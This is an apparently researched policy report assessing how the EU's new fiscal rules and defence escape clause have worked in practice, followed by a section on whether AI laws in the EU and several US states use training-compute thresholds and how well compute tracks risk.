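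The Commission accepted part of this. In June 2026 it announced that countries with the defence clause could ask to extend it to energy security, and it set out the terms in August. The European Commission's *Commission adopts guidance on fiscal flexibility for energy security measures* (2026) allows a government to use up to 0.3% of GDP a year for energy, and 0.6% in total, between 2026 and 2028. Both limits fall within the existing 1.5%. The government must pay for the measures from national funds and have decided on them after 28 February 2026. It sends the Commission a list of the measures with their estimated costs, and the Commission decides case by case which ones qualify.

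Spending on nuclear power, electricity grids, hydrogen and renewables can qualify for the clause, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026). Fossil-fuel subsidies and measures that only cushion high prices cannot. Giorgetti therefore could not use the clause to cut fuel duty, as Il Foglio's *Giorgetti outlines the plan regarding the safeguard clause* (2026) explained. The Commission wanted to reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, which a cut in fuel duty would not do.

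The ceiling stayed at 1.5% of GDP, but the extension to energy still loosens the rules for any country that was not going to reach it. Portugal expected to use only 0.5% of GDP for defence by 2028, so if it obtained the extension, it could add energy projects without coming near the ceiling. A country that already uses the full allowance for defence gains no extra room, and each euro of the allowance it uses for energy leaves a euro less for defence.

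In August Il Foglio described Giorgetti's plan as giving more leeway to energy and less to defence. In November *Clausola salvaguardia Nec Italia* (2026) put Italy's planned use of the clause for defence and energy at up to 0.6% of GDP a year in 2027 and 2028.

### Is a planned increase an exceptional event?

Pench argues that the national clause was the wrong tool for rearmament. Its drafters were thinking of temporary shocks such as natural disasters. After a flood, a government repairs the roads and its budget then returns to its earlier position. But the threat from Russia had been growing for years before 2025, and Pench expected it to last for the foreseeable future.

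The Commission answers that governments need to move quickly to a permanently higher level of defence spending but cannot change the rest of their budgets as fast, so the clause gives them four years to make those adjustments. Article 26 offers some support for this, because it requires exceptional circumstances and a time limit on the deviation but does not require the need for the spending to end when the time is up.

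The economic objection is harder to answer. Economists generally advise governments to borrow for temporary costs and to pay for permanent ones with taxes or cuts elsewhere, since borrowing only postpones the tax increase and adds interest. Pench concludes that only political reasons can justify borrowing for a permanent rise in defence spending. Voters who accept the need for more weapons might still not accept an immediate tax increase or pension cut.

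The defence clause also conflicts with the reasoning behind the 2024 reform. The EU chose to limit spending because governments control it, and left out the items they control least. European governments decide how many tanks to buy, even though they cannot control Russia's behaviour. The clause therefore exempts spending that governments choose, because of the circumstances that prompted it, and the same argument could apply to other urgent priorities. The extension to energy came little more than a year after the Commission proposed the defence allowance.

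The requirement of a "major impact" on public finances has not been hard to meet either. Spain reported that its defence spending had risen by about 0.1% of GDP between 2024 and 2025. The Council of the EU cited this figure and Spain's commitment to meet NATO targets, and concluded that the increase has a major impact. Few governments would fail to meet the requirement if an increase of that size and a commitment to spend more are enough.

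### Can the EU enforce the cap?

Pench also questions the legal basis for the 1.5% limit. Article 26 sets no maximum. Under Article 22(7), another new provision, overruns do not count in the control account while an escape clause is active, and Pench reads this exemption as unconditional. The EU uses the control account to open debt-based procedures, so if it cannot record any overrun while the clause applies, it has no obvious way to punish a government that exceeds the limit.

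The Commission justified the cap as a way to protect fiscal sustainability, one of the conditions in Article 26. Pench found this unconvincing, because the same 1.5% of GDP may be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. The sustainability condition has existed in some form since 2011, but the EU has never defined how to test it and disregarded the condition during the pandemic.

In its later decisions, the Council gives a better legal answer by writing the cap into the permission itself. Portugal, for example, may exceed its spending path only by the rise in its defence spending, up to 1.5% of GDP. Only deviations "allowed by this Recommendation" stay out of the debits. On this reading, Article 22(7) protects only the permitted overrun. That seems reasonable, although a government facing a penalty could still dispute it.

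Pench expected the Commission to announce a firm cap in advance and then hesitate to enforce it. Pench also thought the Commission was unlikely to escalate deficit procedures at all while the security emergency lasted. This second prediction now looks too pessimistic. In November 2026 the Commission asked the Council to escalate the procedures against Bulgaria and Hungary, which had both had the clause since July 2025. These cases show that a government with the clause can still face enforcement, but not what would happen to one that broke the cap by buying too many weapons. That would be a much more awkward case for the other ministers.

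Germany could become that case. In March 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from its national borrowing limit, the "debt brake". The exemption is permanent and has no upper limit, while the EU's is temporary and capped at 1.5% of GDP. Pench thought that Germany could afford the extra borrowing, but that the Commission and the Council would find it increasingly hard to ignore the conflict with the EU's rules. Even so, Pench preferred the EU's clause, because a permanent exemption for one kind of spending encourages officials to relabel other spending to fit and may weaken scrutiny of individual projects.

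The EU's allowance creates the same temptation on a smaller scale. Statisticians, not finance ministers, decide what counts as defence, which protects against relabelling. This protection is weaker for energy, because the Commission has to judge each measure on a list that the government wrote.

### Who needs the clause?

Many of the countries that obtained the clause had little need for it. A country with debt below 60% of GDP and a deficit below 3% can exceed its spending path without penalty. Denmark and Estonia, whose debts are far below 60%, could have raised defence spending without the clause as long as their deficits stayed within the limit. Pench suggests that the Commission invited every country to apply partly to avoid stigma. If only heavily indebted governments had asked for leniency, lenders might have taken the request as a sign of trouble.

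For those governments, the clause removes a legal obstacle, but they still have to borrow the money. Pench thought some would hesitate because lenders might demand higher interest and because defence spending wins few votes. This may help explain why Italy planned to use well under half of the maximum, and why France, already in a deficit procedure when the Commission made its proposal, had not obtained the clause by November 2026.

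Heavily indebted countries may benefit indirectly. Under its Transmission Protection Instrument, the European Central Bank can buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs suddenly jump. One condition is that the country complies with the EU's fiscal rules. A government that raises defence spending within its allowance remains compliant, so it could still qualify for help in a crisis. Pench considers this perhaps the clause's most important practical effect for heavily indebted countries.

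### Returning to the path after 2028

When the clause expires, governments will have to pay for the higher defence spending within an ordinary spending path. The Commission expects them to do this through "gradual re-prioritisations", meaning that defence keeps its larger share of the budget and governments spend less on other things, unless they raise taxes.

Pench notes that the regulation does not say whether, when the clause expires, a government should write a new plan or revise the old one and catch up on the effort it postponed. For most countries the clause and the first four-year plan both end in 2028, so a new plan will follow anyway. Germany's path covers five years, so it will still be running when the clause expires.

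A new plan would probably start from actual spending, as the revised Dutch plan did. Governments would then not have to bring spending back down to the old path, but they would start with a weaker budget balance and need a larger improvement. How much larger depends on how much of the allowance they have used. The example country with a GDP of €1,000 billion might otherwise have been allowed spending growth of 1.9% a year under its next plan. If it has used the full 1.5% of GDP, it must improve its balance by nearly 0.4% of GDP a year more over a four-year adjustment. Under the Commission's conversion formula, that lowers the ceiling on spending growth to about 1.1%. With inflation at 2%, total spending would have to fall by almost 1% a year in real terms unless the government raised taxes. If the country has used only 0.5% of GDP, as Portugal planned, the ceiling falls by less than 0.3 percentage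 points.

The Council acknowledges in its decisions on both Portugal and Spain that full use of the allowance would "likely require an additional fiscal adjustment" after the clause ends. It still considers debt sustainable, because the projected rise is limited and each government has promised to make the adjustment in its next plan. The first reason is fairly strong, since an extra 2% of GDP is small beside the debts many of these countries already have. The promise is a weaker reason, because the ministers who made it may be out of office by 2029, leaving their successors to cut other programmes or raise taxes to pay for weapons an earlier government ordered.

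They could also ask for more time. The Council can extend the clause by a year at a time while the exceptional circumstances persist, and the regulation does not limit the number of extensions.

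## What has happened to spending, deficits and debt under the new rules?

The first spending paths took effect in 2025, and by the end of November 2026 the Commission had assessed every country three times. It judged 19 of the 27 governments compliant in November 2025 and 14 a year later. Deficits and debt across the EU are also rising, and the Commission expects this to continue until at least 2028. But most of the countries that overspend do not have large deficits.

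### Three rounds of verdicts

In November 2025 the Commission relied on forecasts because the first year covered by the paths had not ended. It examined the draft 2026 budgets of 17 euro-area countries and found 12 compliant, according to its *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness*. It judged Croatia, Lithuania and Slovenia to be at risk of non-compliance, meaning a small overrun. It also judged Malta and the Netherlands to be at risk of material non-compliance, meaning an overrun above one of the control account's thresholds. Of the ten other member states, it found seven compliant.

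The second round, in June 2026, was the first to use data on actual budget results. According to the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), eight of the 17 countries outside an excessive deficit procedure complied in 2025, and three more passed because their budgets were in surplus. Lithuania and Slovenia overspent slightly, while Bulgaria, Croatia, Luxembourg and the Netherlands overspent materially. The Commission found that nine of the ten governments in a procedure had taken effective action, and it recommended closing the tenth procedure, Malta's.

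The control account had no legal effect the first time the Commission calculated it from real figures. All four countries with material overruns had debt below 60% of GDP, so the Commission did not have to examine their debt. Slovenia's debt is above 60%, and the Commission warned that a material overrun there in 2026 could lead to a report.

On 24 November 2026, only eight of 17 draft budgets passed, EUbusiness reported. Germany and Finland were at risk of non-compliance, and Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Slovenia were at risk of material non-compliance. Bulgaria got no label because it was waiting for a new corrective path. The two groups of 17 differ slightly, since Latvia was only in the first and Bulgaria only in the second. Federalna also lists the warnings to countries that had no draft budget to assess, which allows a comparison of all 27 countries.

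| Commission's verdict | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 19 | 14 |
| At risk of non-compliance | 6 | 4 |
| At risk of material non-compliance | 2 | 7 |
| No effective action in a deficit procedure | 0 | 2 |

Eleven countries received a worse assessment than the year before, and none received a better one. Bonini (2026) pointed out in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* that Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which had long defended austerity, were now breaking the rules, while countries they used to lecture were complying.

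### What "compliant" covers

Based on the country figures in the European Commission's *Reflecting the economic governance framework in national fiscal policy* (2025), only seven of the 19 governments that passed in November 2025 were expected to keep within their 2026 ceilings. Nine others passed because the defence clause covered their overruns. The last three, Cyprus, Ireland and Portugal, passed because their budgets were in surplus or close to balance.

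The Commission expected three countries, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal, to be more than 0.6% of GDP above their paths by the end of 2026. Without the defence clause, it would have expected ten. For Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, the clause's allowance was already worth the full 1.5% of GDP, which reduced Lithuania's expected overrun from 1.8% of GDP to 0.3%.

The leniency towards countries in surplus resembles the combined rule in Halac and Yared's model, which lets an agent exceed a lower limit if the result is good. Ireland's spending materially exceeded its ceiling in 2025, but the government was running a surplus and its debt ratio was falling. The case for leaving such a country alone is good, but calling it "compliant" is more doubtful, because the same label then covers a government that stayed within its ceiling, one that exceeded it to buy weapons and one that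 exceeded it while tax receipts were high. The European Fiscal Board complained in March 2026 that the labels are hard to interpret, and this seems justified.

Just over a quarter of the national fiscal councils surveyed that winter thought their country would probably meet its 2026 target in full. The Commission's figures put a similar share, seven of 27 countries, within their ceilings unaided. The councils appeared much gloomier than the Commission, but most of that difference may come from what each side counts as meeting the target.

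### Spending verdicts and deficits side by side

The table uses the June 2026 results to sort countries by their spending in 2025 and by their deficits. The first column lists every country that had a deficit above 3% of GDP in 2025 or planned one for 2026.

| Commission's verdict on 2025 spending | Deficit above 3% in 2025 or planned for 2026 | Deficit not above 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden |
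| Too high | Bulgaria, Slovenia | Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands |

The Commission accepted the spending of 12 of the 14 countries with large deficits, but only eight of the 13 others. The defence clause excused several of the 12, and nine of the 12 were already in an excessive deficit procedure, where an overrun can lead to sanctions. The difference therefore does not show that large deficits make governments careful. The five countries without large deficits whose spending it did not accept all have debts below 60% of GDP, so they could overspend without penalty. The overall pattern is what the rules' incentives would predict.

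Greece is the clearest success among the countries in the top right-hand cell. In November 2025 the European Commission expected its debt, the highest in the EU, to fall from 154% of GDP at the end of 2024 to 142% by the end of 2026. Greece was running budget surpluses while its economy grew by about 2% a year.

### Belgium: within its path, with a deficit heading for 5.7%

Belgium kept to its spending path in 2025 with the help of the defence clause. Its deficit that year was 5.2% of GDP and its debt was 107.9%, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's many budgets* (2026).

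The Commission expects Belgian net expenditure to grow by 2.2% in 2026, against a ceiling of 2.5%, The Brussels Times reported on 24 November. If net expenditure is about half of GDP, the government would be roughly 0.15% of GDP below its limit. In 2027 the Commission expects growth of 3.1%, which is above the ceiling, but an allowance of 0.7% of GDP for defence covers the excess. It therefore left the deficit procedure on hold.

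Spending growth of 2.2% is fairly strict, since it would be a cut of about 1% in real terms if Belgian prices rose as fast as the euro-area average of 3.2%. Yet the Commission expects Belgium's deficit to rise from 5.2% of GDP in 2026 to 5.5% in 2027 and 5.7% in 2028 if policy does not change, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission: Interest costs to increase Belgium's budget deficit in 2027* (2026).

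Rising interest payments explain part of this, because they increase the deficit without affecting the control account. With debt at 108% of GDP, if the average interest rate rises by half a percentage point, the deficit grows by more than 0.5% of GDP. That would be as large as the whole increase the Commission forecasts between 2026 and 2028.

The 2028 forecast also extends beyond the spending verdict, which covers only 2026 and 2027. It assumes that the government takes no new measures, so it may include spending that would break the 2028 ceiling. Belgium's official Monitoring Committee projects that federal and social security spending will exceed the EU's limits by a cumulative €8.4 billion by 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to overshoot EU spending limit by another €800 million* (2026). The projected overrun grew by €800 million between July and early December because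 of higher interest costs. But interest cannot cause an overrun of the EU's ceiling, so the committee is probably measuring the savings that the federal government still has to find.

The assessment for 2027 is also provisional. Belgium had no federal budget when the Commission assessed it, so officials used the budgets of Flanders and Wallonia and measures the government had already announced, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium remains on track to meet EU budget rules despite political crisis* (2026). The same article says Belgium must bring its deficit below 3% of GDP by 2029. If the forecast for 2028 is right, that would require cutting the deficit by 2.7% of GDP in a single year.

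### Why compliance and deficits diverge

Some of the divergence is intended. A corrective path reduces an excessive deficit gradually, so a country that starts far above 3% stays above it for several years even if it does everything the Council asks. At the benchmark of 0.5% of GDP a year, a country with a structural deficit of 5.2% needs five years to get below 3%. Austria, for example, is keeping to its spending ceiling while its deficit remains above 3%, according to Heute's *Budget-Zeugnis aus Brüssel* (2026).

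Weak growth can similarly leave a government with a large deficit even when it controls its spending, as in Finland. In November 2025 the European Commission expected the Finnish economy to grow by 0.1% that year. It forecast that spending would be below the path by 0.4% of GDP, before any allowance for defence, but that the deficit would be 4.5% of GDP. The Commission found Finland's draft budget compliant and, at the same time, concluded that its deficit was excessive. By the following June, Finland was in an excessive deficit procedure.

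The defence clause further weakens the link between the spending ceilings and the deficit, because the extra spending it allows still adds to the deficit. The European Commission's *Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation* (2026) puts the EU's combined deficit at 3.6% of GDP in 2026 and 3.8% in 2028. The main causes of the increase in 2026 are defence, interest and help with energy bills, according to Xinhua's *EU economy shows resilience, but inflation, risks cloud outlook* (2026). The ceilings exclude interest and allow extra defence spending, so of the three they fully limit only help with energy bills.

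Pensions and health care count as net expenditure, so when population ageing raises these costs, a government must cut other spending or raise taxes to stay within its ceiling. Ageing therefore makes a spending path harder to keep, but it does not explain why a government that keeps its path still has a large deficit.

In some countries, spending restraint did come with a lower deficit. Romania had a deficit of 9.3% of GDP in 2024. After it adopted savings packages in the summer of 2025, the Commission forecast a deficit of 6.2% for 2026, with spending growth well within that year's ceiling. The Commission also decided not to propose suspending EU funds. The threat of losing those funds may have helped, although a government with a deficit that large would have had to act eventually. By November 2026, Romania was again at risk of exceeding its ceiling.

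### Overspending with a small deficit

The Netherlands faced no penalty for exceeding its ceiling in 2025, because its deficit and debt were well within the treaty limits. The new cabinet's revised plan then raised its ceilings and reset its control account.

The Council adopted the new path on 10 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 24.11.2026 on the Draft Budgetary Plan of the Netherlands* (2026). On 9 October, the Dutch government submitted a draft budget for 2027 that the Commission judged to be at risk of material non-compliance. The Dutch case is evidence against the idea that ministers are more likely to keep promises they have made themselves, at least where breaking them has no consequences.

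Malta shows how unexpected revenue can end a deficit procedure even when a country overspends. Its spending was more than 0.6% of GDP above its path, mostly because of a large overrun in 2024. But revenue grew unexpectedly fast that year, and in 2025 the deficit fell below 3% of GDP. The Commission recommended closing the procedure ahead of its deadline, while noting that spending was above the ceiling in both 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, Malta's next draft budget was again at risk of material non-compliance.

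Spain may be a better test of the reform because its debt is about 100% of GDP, so a spending overrun can have consequences. In November 2025 the Commission forecast growth of 2.9% for that year, a deficit of 2.5% of GDP and falling debt. A country with these figures would have attracted little attention under the old approach. A year later the Commission put Spain at risk of material non-compliance, and Euronews' *Bruselas abre la puerta a un expediente a España* (2026) reported that the country could face a deficit procedure in spring 2027. The structural targets failed to give Spain this kind of warning in the good years before 2008.

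### Italy and Germany on either side of 3%

Italy remained in the EU's excessive deficit procedure because its 2025 deficit was 3.1% of GDP, just above the 3% limit. The Italian statistics office confirmed the figure in September 2026, according to Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen*. The government had hoped to leave the procedure in 2026, before the next election. Spending had also grown faster than the ceiling in 2025, but this mattered less than the deficit, and the excess in the control account over 2024 and 2025 together was marginal.

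The Commission now expects Italy to have corrected its deficit in 2026 and says it may propose closing the procedure in spring 2027. It expects the deficit to stay below 3% in 2027 and 2028 after accounting for the defence and energy clause. However, in November 2025 it forecast that Italy's debt would rise from 136.4% of GDP in 2025 to 137.9% in 2026, even though it expected spending to stay within the ceilings. Italy was the only euro-area country where it expected the gap between interest and growth to push debt up. It also expected large stock-flow adjustments, which are changes in debt that do not pass through the deficit.

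The Commission has examined Germany's deficit in all three rounds without opening a procedure. In November 2025 it expected a German deficit of 3.1% of GDP that year, the same as Italy's eventual figure, but rising defence spending accounted for the whole excess over 3%. In June 2026 it again found no case for a procedure. In November 2026 it concluded that Germany did not meet the deficit criterion but postponed a procedure because the forecast for 2026 was uncertain, according to *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper il Giornale whose headline calls the decision a disgrace.

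The first two decisions are easy to defend. Germany had the defence clause, while Italy did not have it until November 2026, and the test for closing a procedure is stricter than the test for opening one. The third decision is harder to defend, because forecasts are always uncertain and the Commission was willing to act against Bulgaria and Hungary before the year had ended.

### Bulgaria and Hungary

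Hungary's previous government had committed to a deficit of 2.5% of GDP in 2026. In June the Commission forecast 6.2% for 2026 and 5.8% for 2027 (Papp 2026, *Beavatkozást sürget az Európai Unió, 6,2 százalékos magyar költségvetési hiányt vár 2026-ra*). It expected only Poland to have a larger deficit, at 6.5%.

Poland had a larger deficit than Hungary, but the Commission left Poland's procedure on hold and asked the Council to escalate Hungary's. This is the clearest example of how the reform has changed enforcement. Poland's spending stayed within its corrective path after the Commission allowed for defence. In November 2025 the Commission expected Hungary's spending to be 1.9% of GDP above its path by the end of 2026, or 0.5% after the defence allowance. By June 2026 it had classed Hungary as at risk of material non-compliance.

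Grica (2026) reports in *Brüsszel szigorítana Magyarországgal szemben, a Pénzügyminisztérium szerint az előző kormány a felelős* that by November the Commission considered Hungary's case particularly serious, and that the finance ministry blamed the previous government. Whether or not the ministry is right, a spending limit does little to help a new government if most of the year's money is already committed when it takes office.

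Bulgaria joined the euro on 1 January 2026. The Commission found that Bulgaria's spending in 2025 had materially exceeded the ceiling, and a deficit procedure followed. In November 2026 the Commission concluded that Bulgaria had not acted effectively, though it acknowledged that savings in the 2027 draft budget would help. Ionescu (2026), in *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă*, wrote that the country risked an unwelcome first for the euro area.

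Bulgaria is the country nearest to a fine, although its debt was forecast at 28.5% of GDP for 2025, the third-lowest in the EU. France's was 116%, with a deficit of 5.5%, but its procedure is on hold because its spending is close enough to its path. This is an odd result if the rules are meant to prevent debt crises. The Commission could argue that overspending is easier to correct before debt builds up, and that the rules would lose their force if it ignored breaches by countries with little debt, though it already ignores them in the Netherlands. It treats Bulgaria differently mainly because Bulgaria's deficit is also too large, so the old 3% limit still decides which overspending governments face sanctions.

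### What two years of data can show

Assessments of 2025 use actual results, while those of 2026 and 2027 rely on forecasts. Overall deficits and debt are both forecast to rise. The euro area's deficit was 3.1% of GDP in 2024, and the European Commission expects it to reach 3.5% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2028. Xinhua reports that the Commission expects total EU debt to rise from 82.6% of GDP in 2025 to 85.6% in 2028.

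The paths may still have restrained spending despite these figures. Between 2024 and 2026, euro-area defence spending was due to rise from 1.4% to 1.7% of GDP, which accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in the deficit over those years. In June 2026 the European Commission put the cost of new energy support across the EU at 0.07% of GDP for the year, or 0.2% if governments extended it to December. Interest costs were also rising. Together, these items probably exceed the increase in the deficit, so the rest of the budget may have become slightly tighter. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different forecasts and partly from different groups of countries.

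The Commission attributes the restraint in 2025 partly to the new plans. That may be right, but governments such as Belgium's and France's also had to reassure lenders, and nobody knows what they would have spent under the old rules.

The energy shock also makes the overruns hard to interpret. In November 2025 the Commission expected euro-area inflation to settle at around 2%. It now expects 3.2% for 2026 and 3.1% for 2027, which would leave prices at the end of 2027 more than 2% higher than it had expected. The ceilings are in cash terms, so if a government's costs rose in line with consumer prices, it could buy exactly what it had planned and still exceed its path by about 1% of GDP, well above both thresholds. Some of the seven countries at risk of material non-compliance may have approved few new programmes. Others chose to spend more or tax less, for instance by cutting fuel duty. The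 Commission estimated that three-quarters of energy support was going to people and firms regardless of need.

A country's debt can also rise for now while it keeps to its spending path. Eight countries, including the EU's four largest economies, have seven years to adjust, and the debt analysis requires their debt to be falling only by the end of that period. No one can check whether it is until the early 2030s.

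Exceeding a spending path has so far had no consequences when a country's deficit is below 3% of GDP. An earlier test of this will come in spring 2027, when the Commission will have outturn data for 2026. If the data confirm large overruns in Spain or Slovenia, the Commission will have to write its first reports on countries that exceeded their spending paths while their debt was above 60% of GDP.

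## Do AI rules limit compute or risk, and how closely does compute track risk?

The main AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois cap neither computing power nor risk. They use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, then largely let those developers judge how much risk is acceptable. This approach depends on compute tracking risk reasonably well. Compute was already a rough guide to risk when lawmakers chose their thresholds, and newer ways of building and running models have made it less accurate. But estimates of the risk itself are far less reliable than a count of the calculations used in training.

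### What happens when a model crosses a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one A100, an AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 1,000 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. They estimate that this much computing costs about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

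The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

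The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

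In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since written the same figure into law. California did so in *California SB 53* (2025), and New York in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

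| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which duties begin | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly revenue above which all duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate the model | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
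| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Under the state laws, a developer above both thresholds must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

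None of these laws prohibits training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or even a thousand times as much. The compute thresholds are more like the EU's debt reference value of 60% of GDP, above which a government faces closer supervision, than like a spending path. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to requiring a licence. Under that text, from 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But a developer can meet those conditions however large or dangerous its model is. Proposals to cap compute or enforce waits between models go much further.

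### New York's short-lived limit on risk

New York briefly had a law that limited risk directly. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

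Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature passed the amendment in March 2026, before the original act took effect. The amendment removed the ban and replaced the whole article with disclosure and reporting duties close to California's.

The ban addressed the harm that people worry about. But it did not quantify "unreasonable" risk, so a developer could not have been sure before a release whether it was breaking the law. By contrast, a developer can easily tell whether it has used 10²⁶ FLOP.

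### Thresholds for capabilities and for risk

In practice, most safety decisions depend on capability thresholds rather than on compute or an estimate of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies use these thresholds, which are tested abilities that require extra safety measures. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that gives useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon until it has added stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks by 2024. The state laws now require large developers to have one, but the developers still choose the thresholds, and no official has to approve them.

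A risk threshold instead states how likely a given harm may be. American aviation rules allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The EU's AI Act and the three state laws contain no such number.

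Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. Specialists would then work out what level of ability provides that much help, and the company would use that level as its capability threshold. The threshold can be no more precise than the guess about the number of groups. If there are really 200, the model may raise each group's chance of success by only a tenth as much.

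This route still has an advantage over capability thresholds chosen without any risk limit, because it lets a company compare dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths. Companies setting their thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, and have paid less attention to how likely that is. A company may then be very strict about one danger and lax about another without intending to.

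Someone also has to choose an acceptable level of risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits range across industries and countries from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Regulators in established industries disagree by a factor of 100,000, even though they have far more experience of accidents than AI regulators do.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate its training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It can also estimate the figure before training starts, since it has to book the chips and budget for them. Officials therefore know in advance which models to watch, and can require strong security during training.

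Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer has used, because the company that rents out the chips has a record of it and can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's data or designs. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will normally end up with a less capable model if it keeps the same methods. It could lower its score on a particular test while giving up much less capability.

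The filter also spares small companies. By the same estimate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $70 million in 2024, which few universities or start-ups could afford. This protection weakens as chips improve. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, so the same run would cost perhaps $35 million by late 2026.

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a company may do something risky, such as release a model. This is compatible with the case for using compute as a filter, made in another paper that Leonie Koessler co-wrote. Both papers recommend using compute to decide which companies to examine, and the results to decide what those companies must do. California seems to have accepted much of the case for compute. Its Department of Technology will advise each year on updating the law's definitions,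 starting by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### How loose is the link?

More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting data such as text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Heim and Koessler stress that all three connections are imperfect, and the imperfections add up. If each connection has a correlation of 0.9 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so compute accounts for only about half of the variation in risk. If each correlation is 0.8, compute accounts for about a quarter. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody can observe a model's true risk to calculate the real correlations.

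Some of the variation comes from a model's users and from how well other people protect themselves. Harms such as biased hiring depend mostly on how people use a model, so Heim and Koessler would regulate them without reference to compute.

Compute may be an especially poor guide to risk in biology. Specialised biological tools, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of their data. The American executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether any compute threshold makes sense for such tools, since a low one would cover many developers.

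### Better training

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. If the eight-month rate has continued, training that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 needs less than 10²⁴ now.

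The research group Epoch AI gave a much larger figure in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, and it has fallen partly because of cheaper chips, more efficient software and competition between sellers, so the estimate does not mean that the training compute for a given ability falls 13-fold a year.

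The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment of training text. R1 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but the threshold alone might not have flagged R1, one of the most capable models of its time.

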